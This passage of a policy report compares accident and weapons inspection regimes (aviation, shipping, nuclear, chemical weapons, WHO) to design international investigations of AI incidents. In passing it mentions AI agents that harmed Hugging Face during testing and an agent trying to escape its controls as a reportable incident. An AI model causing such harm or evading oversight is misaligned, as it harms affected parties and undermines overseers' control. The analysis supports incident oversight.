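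The new guidance suggests that a state with a conflict of interest may delegate the investigation or invite ICAO or a third country to observe. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2026), written while the amendment was still a draft, confirms that delegation remains voluntary. The draft also deleted the word "available" from a binding standard that gives investigators a right to unrestricted access to all "available" evidence. Officials could read that word as permission to withhold some evidence. Even with these changes, if PS752 happened in 2029, Iran could still insist on investigating it alone.

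### Ships

The International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, made its Casualty Investigation Code compulsory in 2010. The flag state, where the owner has registered the ship, must ensure an investigation of every very serious casualty, meaning the loss of a ship, a death or severe damage to the environment. If the casualty happens in another country's territorial waters, the two states consult on which will lead the investigation. If they fail to agree, they can run separate investigations. As in aviation, the investigators do not assign blame.

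The Code gives other countries a larger role than Annex 13 does. A "substantially interested state" includes any state whose citizens died or suffered serious injury, whose environment suffered severe damage, or that holds important information. The lead investigator must let these states take part as far as practicable. Under a rule like this, Canada would have had a stronger claim to a role in the PS752 investigation.

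In March 2024 the Singapore-flagged container ship *Dali* lost power and brought down a bridge in Baltimore, killing six workers. The American transport safety board led the investigation, and Singapore's investigators took part. The ship was in the harbour with its wiring and data recorder on board, and in November 2025 the board traced the first blackout to a loose wire. The system is weaker on the high seas, where the flag state is often the only one with a duty to investigate. Panama and Liberia, for example, earn fees by registering thousands of ships whose owners live elsewhere. Some flag states have filed accident reports late or not at all.

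An AI treaty could copy the flag state's duty by requiring the host state to investigate serious incidents involving its developers, wherever the harm occurred. The host state can reach the evidence, but it also has the strongest reason to protect the developer, so other interested states would need the right to take part.

### Nuclear accidents

After the Chernobyl reactor exploded on April 26, 1986, the Soviet government said nothing in public until monitors at a Swedish nuclear plant picked up the radiation two days later. Within five months, states had negotiated the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. It requires a state whose accident may spread dangerous radiation across a border to immediately tell the countries at risk, directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The state must report the time, the place, the likely release and the "assumed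 or established cause", and promptly answer requests for more information. But the state does not have to let anyone in to check, and the IAEA's power to demand special inspections is meant for detecting the diversion of nuclear material.

Chernobyl also showed the danger of relying on the host state's account. In August 1986 Soviet scientists gave a detailed presentation in Vienna. The IAEA's safety advisers based their first report largely on it and put most of the blame on the plant's operators. In 1992, with new information from Soviet specialists, they revised the report and gave much more weight to the reactor's design, including control rods that could briefly increase the power when operators inserted them to shut the reactor down. Similarly, a developer that blames an AI failure on the customer's settings may be right, but investigators should examine the system before accepting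 that explanation.

The IAEA sends expert missions when a government asks for or agrees to them. In May 2011, ten weeks after the Fukushima accident, it sent a fact-finding team to Japan, which wanted the visit. Britain's chief nuclear inspector, Mike Weightman, led the team. Its conclusions included the useful and fairly critical finding that Japan had underestimated the tsunami hazard at several sites.

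That June the IAEA's head, Yukiya Amano, proposed stronger checks, with international teams reviewing one in ten of the world's reactors, chosen at random, over three years. Several governments with large nuclear industries objected to anything compulsory. The action plan that IAEA members approved in September only encouraged states to host reviews, and Germany, Switzerland and others complained that it was too weak. Switzerland later tried to add stricter safety rules to the Convention on Nuclear Safety, but in 2015 the parties adopted a non-binding declaration instead.

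This suggests that a disaster may not be enough to produce an AI inspectorate. Six months after Fukushima, public alarm was high and the IAEA already had trained reviewers, yet governments kept the right to refuse its reviews. States adopted the 1986 convention quickly because it required them only to notify others of an accident.

### Where AI evidence lies

Under Annex 13, the state where an accident happens leads the investigation, largely because the wreckage is there. In AI incidents, however, the evidence is usually in a different country from the harm.

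| Type of accident | State that usually leads | Where the main evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| Air | State of occurrence | At the crash site, including the flight recorders |
| Sea | Flag state or coastal state, by agreement | On the ship, if it survives |
| Nuclear | State where the plant is | At the plant |
| AI, if the aviation rule applied | Affected state | On the developer's systems, mostly in the host state |

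In the hospital case from the first section, the aviation rule would put state C in charge of the investigation, but the developer's records would stay in state A. C would therefore have little evidence to examine on the most important questions. Aviation's 30-day rule would not help, because it addresses a state's failure to act rather than its lack of access to evidence.

The Annex partly solves this by requiring any state to give the investigators, on request, all the relevant information it has. American regulators hold a great deal of information about an American airliner because they certified its design, but State A's government may hold almost nothing about an AI agent. A useful AI rule would therefore have to require A to obtain the evidence from the developer, using search powers or court orders if necessary, and to preserve it from the first day. The rest could follow the role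 that aviation gives the state of design, with A appointing a representative, the developer's engineers attending as advisers, and C's chief investigator staying in charge of both.

International rules require airliners to carry flight recorders, so the evidence travels with the aircraft and usually ends up in the country that needs it. States could similarly require companies that sell AI agents for critical work to leave a protected copy of the agent's inputs, outputs and actions with the customer. C would then have a good part of the record without asking anyone. The copy would not include the model's internal workings, and developers would probably resist handing over full reasoning traces. A customer's copy also would not have helped Hugging Face, because the OpenAI agents that harmed it were not agents it had bought.

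Aviation also shows how to handle evidence when the parties don't trust each other with it. For KAL 007, MH17 and PS752, specialists read out the recorders in a country that was neither where the crash happened nor suspected of causing it, and experts from the countries concerned could attend. An AI investigation could use a laboratory in a third country or, if A would not let the model leave, send a third country's experts to the developer's offices. Investigators would still have to check that the developer had supplied the real logs, as ICAO did with the Soviet tapes.

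### Would a no-blame rule work for AI?

The no-blame rule is probably the easiest part of aviation practice to transfer. An investigator of the Hugging Face breach would want to know what OpenAI's on-call staff had seen when they advised that testing could continue, who else knew, and how much pressure the staff were under. They would answer more freely if nobody could use their statements in a lawsuit. A host state might also be more willing to accept an inquiry that cannot blame the state or its company.

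The rule offers a company much less. A developer worries about trade secrets, customers and its share price, and a finding that it removed a safeguard would hurt it even if the report never mentioned fault. Airlines and manufacturers have similar fears, but they cannot easily keep investigators away from a crash site, and they need regulators' approval to keep their aircraft flying. AI developers mostly control their own evidence, and they don't need a comparable licence that depends on cooperating.

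Deliberate acts are harder still to investigate. After MH17, the safety investigation took 15 months and left the question of responsibility to courts and governments, which took years longer. Victims of an AI-assisted attack might find such a delay intolerable. The two kinds of inquiry can run in parallel, and Annex 13 already requires investigators to inform the security authorities at once if they suspect unlawful interference. An AI body would need an equivalent rule. It would also need to make clear which records prosecutors could see, because otherwise engineers would have no reason to believe the promise of protection.

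### Aviation principles in AI incident reporting

*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) argues in detail for borrowing from aviation, nuclear power and the control of dangerous biological research. Before releasing an advanced system, a developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the system poses no unacceptable threat. Any event that weakened a claim in this argument would count as an incident, even if nobody had been hurt. The developer would have to report it to a government agency within 24 hours. The agency could then question the model extensively, examine some of its internal workings and order all relevant developers to improve their safeguards.

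The broad definition is the most convincing part. Aviation investigators have long studied near misses, and under the Annex an accident and a serious incident differ "only in the result". Under Ortega's rule, an agent that tried to escape its controls and failed would probably be reportable, whereas the OECD and EU definitions require harm to have occurred. Reporting also works better when people trust the recipient. In the United States, pilots and controllers can report mistakes confidentially to NASA, which has no power to punish them, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report promptly.

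Ortega's comparison supports less than it may seem to, because it rests mainly on how many people each technology could kill in the worst case, and technologies with similar potential death tolls may not leave similar evidence. His regime covers systems that a company has already released to the public, so it would leave out the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, although he accepts that it could in principle extend to internal use. His agency would also issue binding orders, while American air accident investigators only make recommendations and leave rule-making to a separate regulator. Having one agency do both jobs would get faults fixed faster but might make companies more guarded with investigators.

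Above all, the proposed American agency would have legal authority over American companies, but a foreign government could not use it to obtain evidence. Better technology will not remove the need for cooperation. In *Beyond Training*, which includes aviation safety reporting among its models for monitoring AI, Ansari (2026) assessed twenty ways to monitor, verify or control AI systems in use. Fifteen could build on technology already in commercial products, but Ansari rated none of the twenty adequate against a highly capable state that was running the system itself.

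## What happens when the state that holds the evidence is under suspicion?

Investigators can reach findings against a hostile government if enough of the evidence is beyond its control. An international team identified who had carried out several chemical attacks in Syria even though the Syrian government refused to let the team into the country. North Korea, by contrast, kept nuclear inspectors from establishing how much plutonium it had made. The World Health Organization (WHO) still cannot say how the COVID-19 pandemic began, partly because China has not supplied the records the WHO asked for. Treaties obliged Syria and North Korea to admit inspectors, but China had no such obligation.

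### Inspections that a state may not refuse

Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, lets any party demand a challenge inspection, which is a short-notice inspection of any place on another party's territory. The accused state "shall permit" it. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out the inspections. The treaty has 193 parties, including the United States, China and Russia.

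The OPCW's Director-General must give the accused state at least 12 hours' notice before the inspection team arrives. The organisation's 41-member Executive Council can cancel the inspection only within 12 hours of receiving the request, and only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Cancelling requires the votes of three-quarters of all members, which means at least 31 governments, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. Absences and abstentions therefore help the inspection go ahead. In the Security Council, by contrast, a single permanent member can be enough to stop an inquiry.

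The accused state has some control over what the inspectors see. Under the rules on managed access, it may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit chemical analysis to substances relevant to the treaty. If it withholds full access to a room, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that nothing forbidden is happening there. The two sides may also negotiate the boundary of the site, under rules reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists. These procedures can keep the inspectors out for up to 108 hours after they land, though the inspectors can monitor vehicles leaving the site in the meantime.

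Five days may be too short to remove every chemical trace from a factory, but an AI developer could alter or delete its logs in minutes without any vehicle leaving the building.

American law also contains an exception that is not in the treaty. The 1998 act that implements the Convention allows the president to deny an inspection that may threaten national security. Using this power would probably breach the treaty, but it would still keep the inspectors out.

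### Why nobody has requested one

No government has requested a challenge inspection since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997. The United States accused Iran for years of violating the treaty but never requested an inspection. Trapp (2019), in *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, suggests that governments feared the political risks and worried that a badly run first inspection would damage the procedure. Trapp, who advised on the treaty's negotiation and then worked at the OPCW for 13 years, also says the organisation preferred consensus. Its documents rarely used the word "non-compliance" in its early years.

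The accuser has other reasons to hesitate. It must support its request with information, which may reveal what its spies know. If the inspectors find nothing, because the suspicion was wrong or because somebody removed the evidence in time, the accused state gains an official report in its favour. The accused state may also demand an inspection of the accuser in return.

Fear of losing a vote does not seem to be the main obstacle. When the Executive Council approved a plan to eliminate Syria's chemical weapons in September 2013, it let any party name a further Syrian site for inspection. The Council could not stop such a visit, though the Director-General could decide it was unwarranted. Trapp records that nobody used this procedure either.

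*Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States and its allies should have requested an inspection in April 2018 instead of bombing Syrian sites after a chemical attack in Douma. An inspection could have tested their claims about what those sites contained. But the allies also wanted to punish and deter Syria, which no inspection could have done. The threat of inspection may deter some governments from cheating, but it did not deter Syria, which went on using chemical weapons after it joined the Convention.

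### The 2013 mission to Syria

Syria had not yet joined the Convention when the first reports of chemical attacks emerged, but the UN could still investigate under the Secretary-General's Mechanism. The General Assembly set up this procedure in 1987, and the Security Council endorsed it the following year. Any UN member can report an alleged chemical or biological attack, and the Secretary-General can then open an inquiry without a vote. According to the UN disarmament office's page *Secretary-General’s Mechanism for Investigation of Alleged Use of Chemical and Biological Weapons*, the procedure now covers countries outside the Convention and cases involving biological weapons, which have no inspectorate of their own. The investigators still need the state's permission to enter.

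On March 20, 2013, Syria itself made the first request for a UN investigation, into an attack the previous day in Khan al-Asal, near Aleppo, that had reportedly killed 25 people. Syria blamed the attack on "armed terrorist groups". Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon set up a mission on March 21. By then Britain and France had also asked him to investigate alleged attacks elsewhere in Syria.

Syria wanted an inquiry into Khan al-Asal alone, while the UN maintained that it had to consider every credible allegation. The mission's final report, in the United Nations' *Identical letters dated 13 December 2013 from the Secretary-General* (2013), describes how an advance team flew to Cyprus on April 7 to be ready for an early agreement. The team left five weeks later without entering Syria. The mission reached Damascus only on August 18, after Syria agreed to visits to three sites.

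Three days later, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin struck the Ghouta suburbs of Damascus and killed hundreds of people. The inspectors were staying a few miles away, and several governments demanded that they go to Ghouta immediately. Western leaders were threatening air strikes. Syria gave permission on August 25, and the inspectors went in the next day. They took samples from the ground and survivors, and found "clear and convincing evidence" of chemical weapons, as quoted by the American Society of International Law.

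The mission never reached Khan al-Asal because the area was too dangerous. It had credible information that someone had used chemical weapons there, but it could not verify this independently without its own samples. The five-month wait therefore harmed the inquiry that Syria itself had asked for. Governments reported 16 alleged attacks. The mission investigated seven and concluded that chemical weapons had been used in five.

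The mission was asked to establish whether anyone had used chemical weapons, but it was not allowed to say who. This limit probably made it easier for Syria to accept the mission. But the report on Ghouta gave the directions two rockets had come from, and journalists and human rights researchers traced these back to a government military base. Other analysts objected that one type of rocket could not have flown that far. Governments still accused each other, and the inspectors who had examined the craters could not help settle the argument.

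### A second mission that needed Syria's agreement

Syria joined the Convention in September 2013 under a deal between Russia and the United States that averted the air strikes. It gave up the chemical weapons it had declared, but reports of chlorine attacks followed in 2014. The OPCW already had treaty procedures for such cases, but its Director-General instead negotiated with the Syrian government to create a new body, the Fact-Finding Mission. The Executive Council endorsed it afterwards.

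This got inspectors to work quickly, but Trapp points out that the members never negotiated terms of reference, so the mission depended on what Syria, and later Russia, would support. The lack of agreed terms also made it easier for governments that disliked the mission's conclusions to attack its procedures. The mission had the same limit on attributing responsibility as its UN predecessor.

The mission's investigation of an October 2016 attack in Kafr Zeita, a town in Hama province, shows how it could work without reaching a site. It obtained one of the industrial gas cylinders from the attack, engraved with the formula for chlorine. Laboratory tests and simulations of the damage linked the cylinder to the attack, and the OPCW (2022) reported reasonable grounds to believe it had been used as a weapon.

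OPCW inspectors had Syria's permission to investigate the 2018 attack at Douma, but they entered the town only two weeks afterward, when Syrian and Russian forces controlled it. Their report found that the attack had probably involved chlorine. Russia and Syria rejected the report, and two former OPCW inspectors disputed how their colleagues had reached that conclusion. The OPCW answered that the two had not seen all the later evidence. With agreed rules and prompt access, the investigators would have found it easier to defend their work.

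### Attribution by the Security Council

In August 2015 the Security Council unanimously created the Joint Investigative Mechanism, staffed by the UN and the OPCW, to identify who was using chemical weapons in Syria. According to UNODA, no other past UN or OPCW inquiry had the power to do this. The Council did not need Syria's consent to create the team, but Russia could have vetoed it.

Over two years, the team blamed the Syrian government for three chlorine attacks and for the sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. It also blamed the armed group Islamic State for two attacks with mustard agent. Russia vetoed an extension of the team's mandate in October 2017, two days before the team reported on Khan Shaykhun, and blocked two more attempts to extend it in November.

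Russia complained that the team had not visited Khan Shaykhun and had taken no samples at the airbase that Western governments linked to the attack. These were real gaps in the evidence, but closing the inquiry made it impossible to fill them.

### Attribution by majority vote

Britain then led a campaign to give the OPCW the job. In June 2018, the Convention's parties voted 82 to 24 to have its staff identify the perpetrators of attacks in Syria. Such decisions need two-thirds of those voting, and no state has a veto. Some opponents argued that this amounted to amending the Convention and trespassed on the Security Council's authority. The legal objection has some basis, since the OPCW had never had such a team, but the treaty does make the parties' conference responsible for reviewing compliance. The vote also weakened the members' practice of deciding mostly by consensus, and later that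 year they had to vote on the budget too.

The new Investigation and Identification Team started work in 2019. It had authority from the members but could not compel anyone to provide evidence, and Syria denied it entry. It nevertheless published four reports from outside the country:

- In April 2020 it held the Syrian air force responsible for three attacks on Ltamenah in March 2017. According to Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention*, the OPCW's staff had never before formally accused a party of using chemical weapons.
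- A year later it blamed the air force for a chlorine attack on the town of Saraqeb that affected 12 people, as described in BBC News' *Syrian air force behind 2018 chlorine attack on Saraqeb, OPCW finds*.
- In January 2023 it reached the same conclusion about Douma, where chlorine killed 43 people, according to Arab News' *Watchdog blames Syria’s air force for deadly chlorine attack* (2023).
- In 2024 it attributed a 2015 mustard attack on Marea to Islamic State.

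In April 2021 the Convention's parties responded to the first two reports by suspending Syria's voting rights in the OPCW, a penalty they had never imposed before.

The fifth report, which the OPCW (2026) published in January, returns to the Kafr Zeita attack and shows how the team works. The cylinder had been in the OPCW's custody since April 2017. The investigators reviewed more than 15,600 files and 53 witness statements, and consulted nine outside experts. They had more than 40,000 possible trajectories simulated to work out how the cylinder had arrived. They also tested the claim that somebody had staged the attack, for instance by placing an old cylinder at the scene. They concluded that a Syrian military helicopter had dropped the cylinder, injuring 35 people identified by name and affecting dozens more.

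Assad's government never answered the team's questions about Kafr Zeita. Assad fled Syria in December 2024, and his successors promised full access. In September 2025, Syrian officials gave the team documents about the attack, the first time Syria had cooperated with one of the team's investigations. The team still did not visit Kafr Zeita, because conditions there made the trip difficult and, after nine years of damage, the site was unlikely to reveal more about who was responsible.

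The team's standard of proof is "reasonable grounds", which is lower than a criminal court's, and some evidence appears only in a confidential annex for member states. But even after Syria began cooperating, the team obtained no concrete information to support the former government's denials about Kafr Zeita. The new government's documents concerned that attack, so they provided no check on the four earlier reports. Despite Syria's cooperation, 19 of the 26 problems the OPCW had identified in the country's declaration of its chemical weapons were still unresolved in June 2025 (UN News, 2025).

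### North Korea's refusal

The IAEA normally inspects nuclear sites that a state has declared. Under its standard agreements, it can also request a special inspection elsewhere if the information the state provides is inadequate. When access is urgent, the agency's Board of Governors can call on the state to allow it before any dispute is settled.

North Korea's agreement took effect in April 1992. The government declared that it had separated plutonium once, in 1990, and had obtained about 90 grams. Inspectors took samples at its nuclear complex in Yongbyon, and the chemistry indicated that North Korea had separated plutonium several times. American satellite photographs showed two undeclared sites that looked like stores for nuclear waste, where further samples could have revealed how much plutonium it had actually separated.

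In February 1993 the IAEA's head, Hans Blix, requested a special inspection of both sites. North Korea replied that they were military sites with no connection to its nuclear programme. The Board looked at the photographs and gave North Korea a month to comply. On March 12 North Korea announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which obliged it to accept inspections. On April 1 the Board declared North Korea in breach of its safeguards agreement and reported it to the Security Council. China opposed sanctions, and in May the Council only called on North Korea to cooperate. In June, after talks with the United States, North Korea suspended its withdrawal a day before it would have taken effect.

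In spring 1994, North Korea removed about 8,000 fuel rods from its reactor without letting inspectors record where each had been. The rods were the best remaining evidence of how long the reactor had run, and so of how much plutonium it might have produced. Deleting the logs after an AI incident would destroy evidence in a similar way.

In October, the United States and North Korea agreed to freeze the plant in exchange for a new power station, but they postponed the inspection until much of the station was built. The station was never finished, and the IAEA never carried out the special inspection. North Korea announced its final withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

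The request had some value because it made the suspicion public, and the resulting crisis led to a freeze that lasted about eight years. But it showed that a determined government could turn a question about old plutonium into a negotiation about other issues. The IAEA did not request a special inspection in Syria after 2008, even though the government allowed only one visit to the remains of a suspected reactor that Israel had bombed.

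### The search for the origin of COVID-19

WHO has much weaker powers. Under the International Health Regulations, a government must notify WHO within 24 hours of assessing that an outbreak may be an international emergency. WHO can also ask about reports from other sources, and the government must give at least an initial reply within 24 hours. WHO can offer to help assess the outbreak on site. If the government declines, WHO may share what it knows with other states, but it cannot send a team.

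In May 2020 WHO's members asked it to help find the animal source of the new coronavirus. WHO negotiated the terms with China and set up a joint study with 17 Chinese and 17 international experts. The international team spent four weeks in Wuhan in early 2021, the first two in quarantine. Chinese scientists had collected most of the data and done much of the analysis beforehand.

The joint report, published in March, called it "likely to very likely" that the virus had reached people through an intermediate animal, and "extremely unlikely" that it had come from a laboratory. WHO's Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said on the day of publication that the team had struggled to obtain raw data and that the laboratory hypothesis needed more investigation. Fourteen governments, including the American and British, complained about delays and incomplete access. For example, the international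 experts had asked for individual records of 174 early patients but received mainly summaries.

The judgment about the laboratories was the weakest part of the study. The team had visited them and questioned staff but had neither the mandate nor the time to audit them. In July 2021, WHO proposed a second phase that would have included an audit, but China rejected it.

WHO then created a permanent group of outside scientists, the Scientific Advisory Group for the Origins of Novel Pathogens (SAGO). In June 2025 the group reported that most of the available evidence supported a natural spread from animals, either directly from bats or through another species. It could neither investigate nor exclude a laboratory accident, because much of the information it needed was missing. It had asked China for:

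- hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients;
- more detail about the animals sold at Wuhan's markets;
- information about the work and safety conditions at Wuhan's laboratories.

China maintains that it has shared what it had and that the search should move to other countries. That became harder to accept in 2023, when Chinese scientists briefly posted genetic data from samples taken at a Wuhan market in early 2020 to an international database. Foreign researchers downloaded the data and found traces of raccoon dogs, which can catch the virus. Other governments also withheld information. SAGO failed to obtain intelligence reports that they had cited in support of a laboratory accident.

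WHO set up the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response at its members' request, with Helen Clark and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, former leaders of New Zealand and Liberia, as chairs. In 2021 the panel proposed that WHO should get samples, short-notice access to outbreak sites, and standing visas for international experts. It also proposed letting WHO publish information about dangerous outbreaks without a government's approval.

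Governments did not adopt the proposal for access. The 2024 amendments to the Regulations added an alert level, the "pandemic emergency", and new arrangements for funding and oversight, but WHO still needs an invitation to enter a country. Negotiators also dropped a milder American proposal from 2022, which would have given a government 48 hours to accept or reject an offer of on-site help and required it to explain a rejection to other states. The Pandemic Agreement of 2025 covers prevention, research and the sharing of samples and vaccines. It contains no right of entry and states that WHO gains no authority to direct national laws or policies.

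### Why some inquiries reached findings

| Inquiry | Whose agreement it needed | Where the main evidence was | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN mission, 2013 | Syria's, for entry | Attack sites and victims | Use in five cases; no attribution |
| OPCW Fact-Finding Mission | Syria's, for its creation and for entry | Attack sites, victims and recovered munitions | Use or likely use in many cases; no attribution |
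| Joint Investigative Mechanism | The Security Council's, including Russia's | Largely outside the government's control | Syria responsible for four attacks, Islamic State for two |
| Investigation and Identification Team | Two-thirds of the OPCW members voting | Largely outside the government's control | Attribution in all five reports |
| IAEA in North Korea | North Korea's, in practice | Two sites at Yongbyon | Declaration shown to be wrong; amount of plutonium unknown |
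| WHO joint study and SAGO | China's | Chinese hospitals, markets and laboratories | Origin not established |

Control of territory explains much of the difference. Most of the Syrian attacks hit places that the government did not control at the time, so rescuers could film the damage, doctors could take samples, and witnesses could leave the country and talk. China and North Korea controlled every relevant site. The IAEA discovered North Korea's false declaration only because its inspectors had taken samples before the government stopped cooperating.

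The power to end an inquiry mattered almost as much. The Joint Investigative Mechanism and the OPCW's later team did similar work with similar evidence, but Russia could end only the first. Majority voting also gave the later team time. It published its conclusions on Kafr Zeita more than nine years after the attack, after the government that had denied it access had fallen.

The teams investigating the attacks in Syria also had a question that outsiders could answer. They needed to find out who had dropped a cylinder, which they could largely do from wreckage, flight records and witnesses, and they did not have to explain why a commander had ordered the attack. After an AI incident, it is usually easier to identify whose system was involved than to explain why it acted as it did, because the explanation lies in the developer's records. In this respect an AI inquiry would resemble the one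 in Wuhan more than those in Syria.

A legal duty to admit inspectors would have changed how other governments could respond to China, though it would not have opened the Wuhan laboratories, just as it did not open the sites at Yongbyon. The IAEA's Board declared North Korea in breach less than two months after Blix's request, whereas China could turn down the second phase of WHO's study without breaking any clear rule.

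## How much does voluntary acceptance cost an investigating body?

An investigating body that depends on voluntary acceptance can lose most of its reach, even when many states accept it. Of the parties to its treaty, 45% have accepted the Fact-Finding Commission for the laws of war, but both states have accepted it in only about 20% of the possible pairs of opponents. An AI body accepted by 150 states, but not the United States or China, would cover at most about 10% of the computing power in the largest known AI clusters. Some of this loss is avoidable, because a treaty's procedure for consent affects how many states consent and how easily they can withdraw.

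### Opt-in, opt-out and compulsory designs

The "optional clause" in the Statute of the International Court of Justice lets a state declare that it accepts the Court's jurisdiction in disputes with any other state that has done the same. *Prior Consent by States to the Jurisdiction of International Courts and Tribunals* (Vermeer and Akande, 2019) describes the clause as a compromise between small and middle powers, which wanted compulsory jurisdiction, and the great powers, which wanted to decide case by case or treaty by treaty. In February 2026 Iceland became the 75th state with a declaration in force, according to ASIL's *International Law in Brief*. Those 75 states make up 39% of UN members.

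Many of these states have accepted less than the count suggests. Penny (2026) points out in *Compulsory in Name Only* that 58 of the 74 declarations before Iceland's contained at least one substantive reservation. Britain is the only permanent member of the Security Council that has a declaration.

The Convention against Torture lets states opt out of its inquiry procedure. Under that procedure, a committee of independent experts can open a confidential inquiry when it receives "well-founded indications" that a state practises torture systematically, according to the Convention against Torture Initiative. A state can opt out only when it signs or joins the Convention, and one that has accepted the procedure cannot reject it later without leaving the whole Convention. A state that opted out may reverse that decision at any time under Article 28, reproduced by the Asia Pacific Forum, and Belarus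 had done so by 2002, according to the UN Committee against Torture. The United Nations' *Convention against Torture and Other Cruel, Inhuman or Degrading Treatment or Punishment* page listed 173 parties in spring 2024, and roughly nine in ten, including the United States but not China, have left the procedure in place.

A state can accept an inquiry and still refuse to admit the investigators, because the committee can visit a country only with its agreement. The Atlas of Torture lists four new inquiries since 2008, in Egypt, Lebanon, Nepal and Brazil. Egypt did not agree to a visit, so the committee relied on other sources, and in 2017 it published its conclusion that torture was systematic there.

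The 1999 protocol to the UN convention on women's rights contains a similar opt-out, which only a handful of its roughly 115 parties have used. But joining the protocol is also voluntary, and about 70 parties to the main convention, including China, have not joined it. The United States has not even joined the main convention.

The UN Watercourses Convention, a 1997 treaty on rivers and lakes shared between countries, makes fact-finding compulsory. A guide to the convention's *Article 33* explains that either side in a dispute can demand an inquiry after six months of negotiation. Each side names one member of a three-person commission, and the chair comes from a third country. If they cannot agree on a chair within three months, either side can ask the UN Secretary-General to appoint one. A state cannot block the inquiry by refusing to name its member, because the Secretary-General can then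 appoint an outsider to conduct it alone. Both sides must provide information and admit the investigators to their territory. The findings are not binding, but the parties must consider the recommendations in good faith.

In a 1996 debate on the draft *Convention on the Law of the Non-Navigational Uses of International Watercourses*, recorded by the United Nations, one speaker said the drafters had emphasised fact-finding because a fair solution to such technical disputes depends on the facts. The Dutch Treaty Database lists 43 parties to the convention. The latest is Malawi, for which it takes effect in November 2026. Vietnam has reserved the right to choose how to settle a dispute whatever the other side decides, which may weaken even the convention's compulsory fact-finding procedure. No state is known to have used that procedure.

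| Procedure | States that have accepted | How a state can stay out | How it can leave later |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICJ optional clause (opt-in) | 75 of 193 | Make no declaration | End its declaration, in some cases at once |
| Torture inquiries (opt-out) | Roughly nine in ten of 173 | Reject the procedure when joining | Leave the Convention, with a year's notice |
| Women's rights inquiries (opt-out) | Nearly all of about 115 | Avoid the protocol, or reject the procedure when joining | Leave the protocol, with six months' notice |
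| Watercourses fact-finding (compulsory) | 43 | Avoid the Convention | The treaty has no withdrawal clause |

### How much of the difference comes from the default?

States seem more likely to accept the Court's jurisdiction when acceptance is the default. *Treaty Options* (Galbraith, 2013) argues that the framing of a choice influences governments in ways that a purely rational model would not predict. Hyvarinen's summary of the figures, in *Why legal form matters at international climate negotiations*, shows that only a small percentage of states opted in to the Court's jurisdiction over disputes about a treaty, while 80% stayed in when the treaty let them opt out. The UN climate convention uses an opt-in, and only the Netherlands had accepted the Court's jurisdiction under it at the time.

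One explanation is status quo bias, the tendency to keep whatever arrangement already applies. ESIL's *Behavioral International Law and Economics* gives this bias as a reason legal defaults are so important. More ordinary explanations are that a ministry may never get round to preparing a declaration nobody at home is asking for, and that a government draws attention to itself by opting out of torture inquiries.

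But the treaties in such a comparison differ in more than their defaults. Negotiators may choose an opt-in where they expect resistance, and that resistance would then explain some of the low acceptance. Comparing two procedures within one treaty avoids this problem, because the members are the same. The Convention against Torture also lets individuals complain to the committee, but only against states that have opted in. About 70 states, or four in ten members, have done so, while nine in ten accept the inquiries. A finding of systematic torture is a graver accusation than a ruling on one person's complaint, so the seriousness of the procedure cannot easily explain the gap. The frequency of its use might, since complaints arrive every year and inquiries are rare.

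All 43 parties to the Watercourses Convention are subject to compulsory fact-finding, but only Botswana, Hungary, Montenegro and the Netherlands have opted in, in some form, to a binding decision by the Court or by arbitrators. The default explains only part of this gap, because a government can also ignore an unwelcome recommendation more easily than a judgment.

Governments with strong views read the clauses carefully. When China joined the Convention against Torture, it opted out of inquiries. The United States accepted inquiries but opted out of the clause on the International Court of Justice. An opt-out clause in an AI treaty would probably bring in many states that had no firm opinion about investigations. It would be less likely to bring in a state that hosted a leading developer and had its lawyers review the draft.

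### Counting states, pairs and computing power

Because the Fact-Finding Commission normally needs both sides' acceptance, its reach depends on pairs of states. Pick one party to its treaty at random, and the chance that it has accepted is 78 in 175, or 44.6%. If it has, 77 of the remaining 174 have accepted too. Multiplying the two fractions gives the share of pairs covered:

78 × 77 ÷ (175 × 174) = 19.7%

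The share of pairs of states covered is always close to the square of the share of states that accept. The Commission would need 124 acceptances to cover half of all pairs. The optional clause, which 75 of 193 states have accepted, covers 15% of pairs before reservations apply.

Much of this loss comes from requiring both sides to accept. The torture committee needs only the acceptance of the state under investigation. Under that rule, the Commission would cover 44.6% of possible accused states rather than 19.7% of pairs. An AI treaty could do the same by letting any affected state ask for an inquiry. But a state could then use the procedure without exposing its own companies to it, which removes a reason to join.

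The pairs calculation treats every pair of states as equally likely to have a dispute, so Russia and Ukraine, one pair among 15,225, count no more than Norway and Uruguay. The measure is even less suitable for shared rivers. The Watercourses Convention covers only about 5% of the world's pairs of states, but most of the other 95% share no river.

With AI, most of the evidence is in very few places. In 2025 the United States had 75% of the computing power of the 500 largest known AI clusters, China had 15% and the rest of the world had 10%, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). Suppose 150 of the 193 UN members accept an AI investigating body, but the United States and China do not. The body would then cover 78% of UN members but, on the 2025 figures, at most 10% of that computing power.

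| Measure | Coverage | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| States | 78% | How much AI each state hosts |
| Pairs of states | 60% | Which pairs are likely to have a dispute |
| Notable AI models produced in 2025 | At most 12% | How widely people use each model, and where |
| Computing power of the 500 largest known clusters | At most 10% | Unknown clusters, who controls each one, and where harm occurs |

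The last two figures are upper limits because some of the other 41 states outside the body may also have developers or clusters. The figure for models comes from the same UN report, which counts 59 models from American institutions, 35 from Chinese ones and 13 from everywhere else.

Computing power is the most useful of these measures for an investigator who needs a developer's records, but it is a rough guide because it shows only where the machines are. If an American company runs a large data centre in Norway, the machines count as Norwegian, although the people who trained the model and their records may be in California. A harmful agent can also run on a few rented servers that would never appear among the top 500. The measure also does not cover evidence on the victim's side, for which investigators would need only the affected state's consent.

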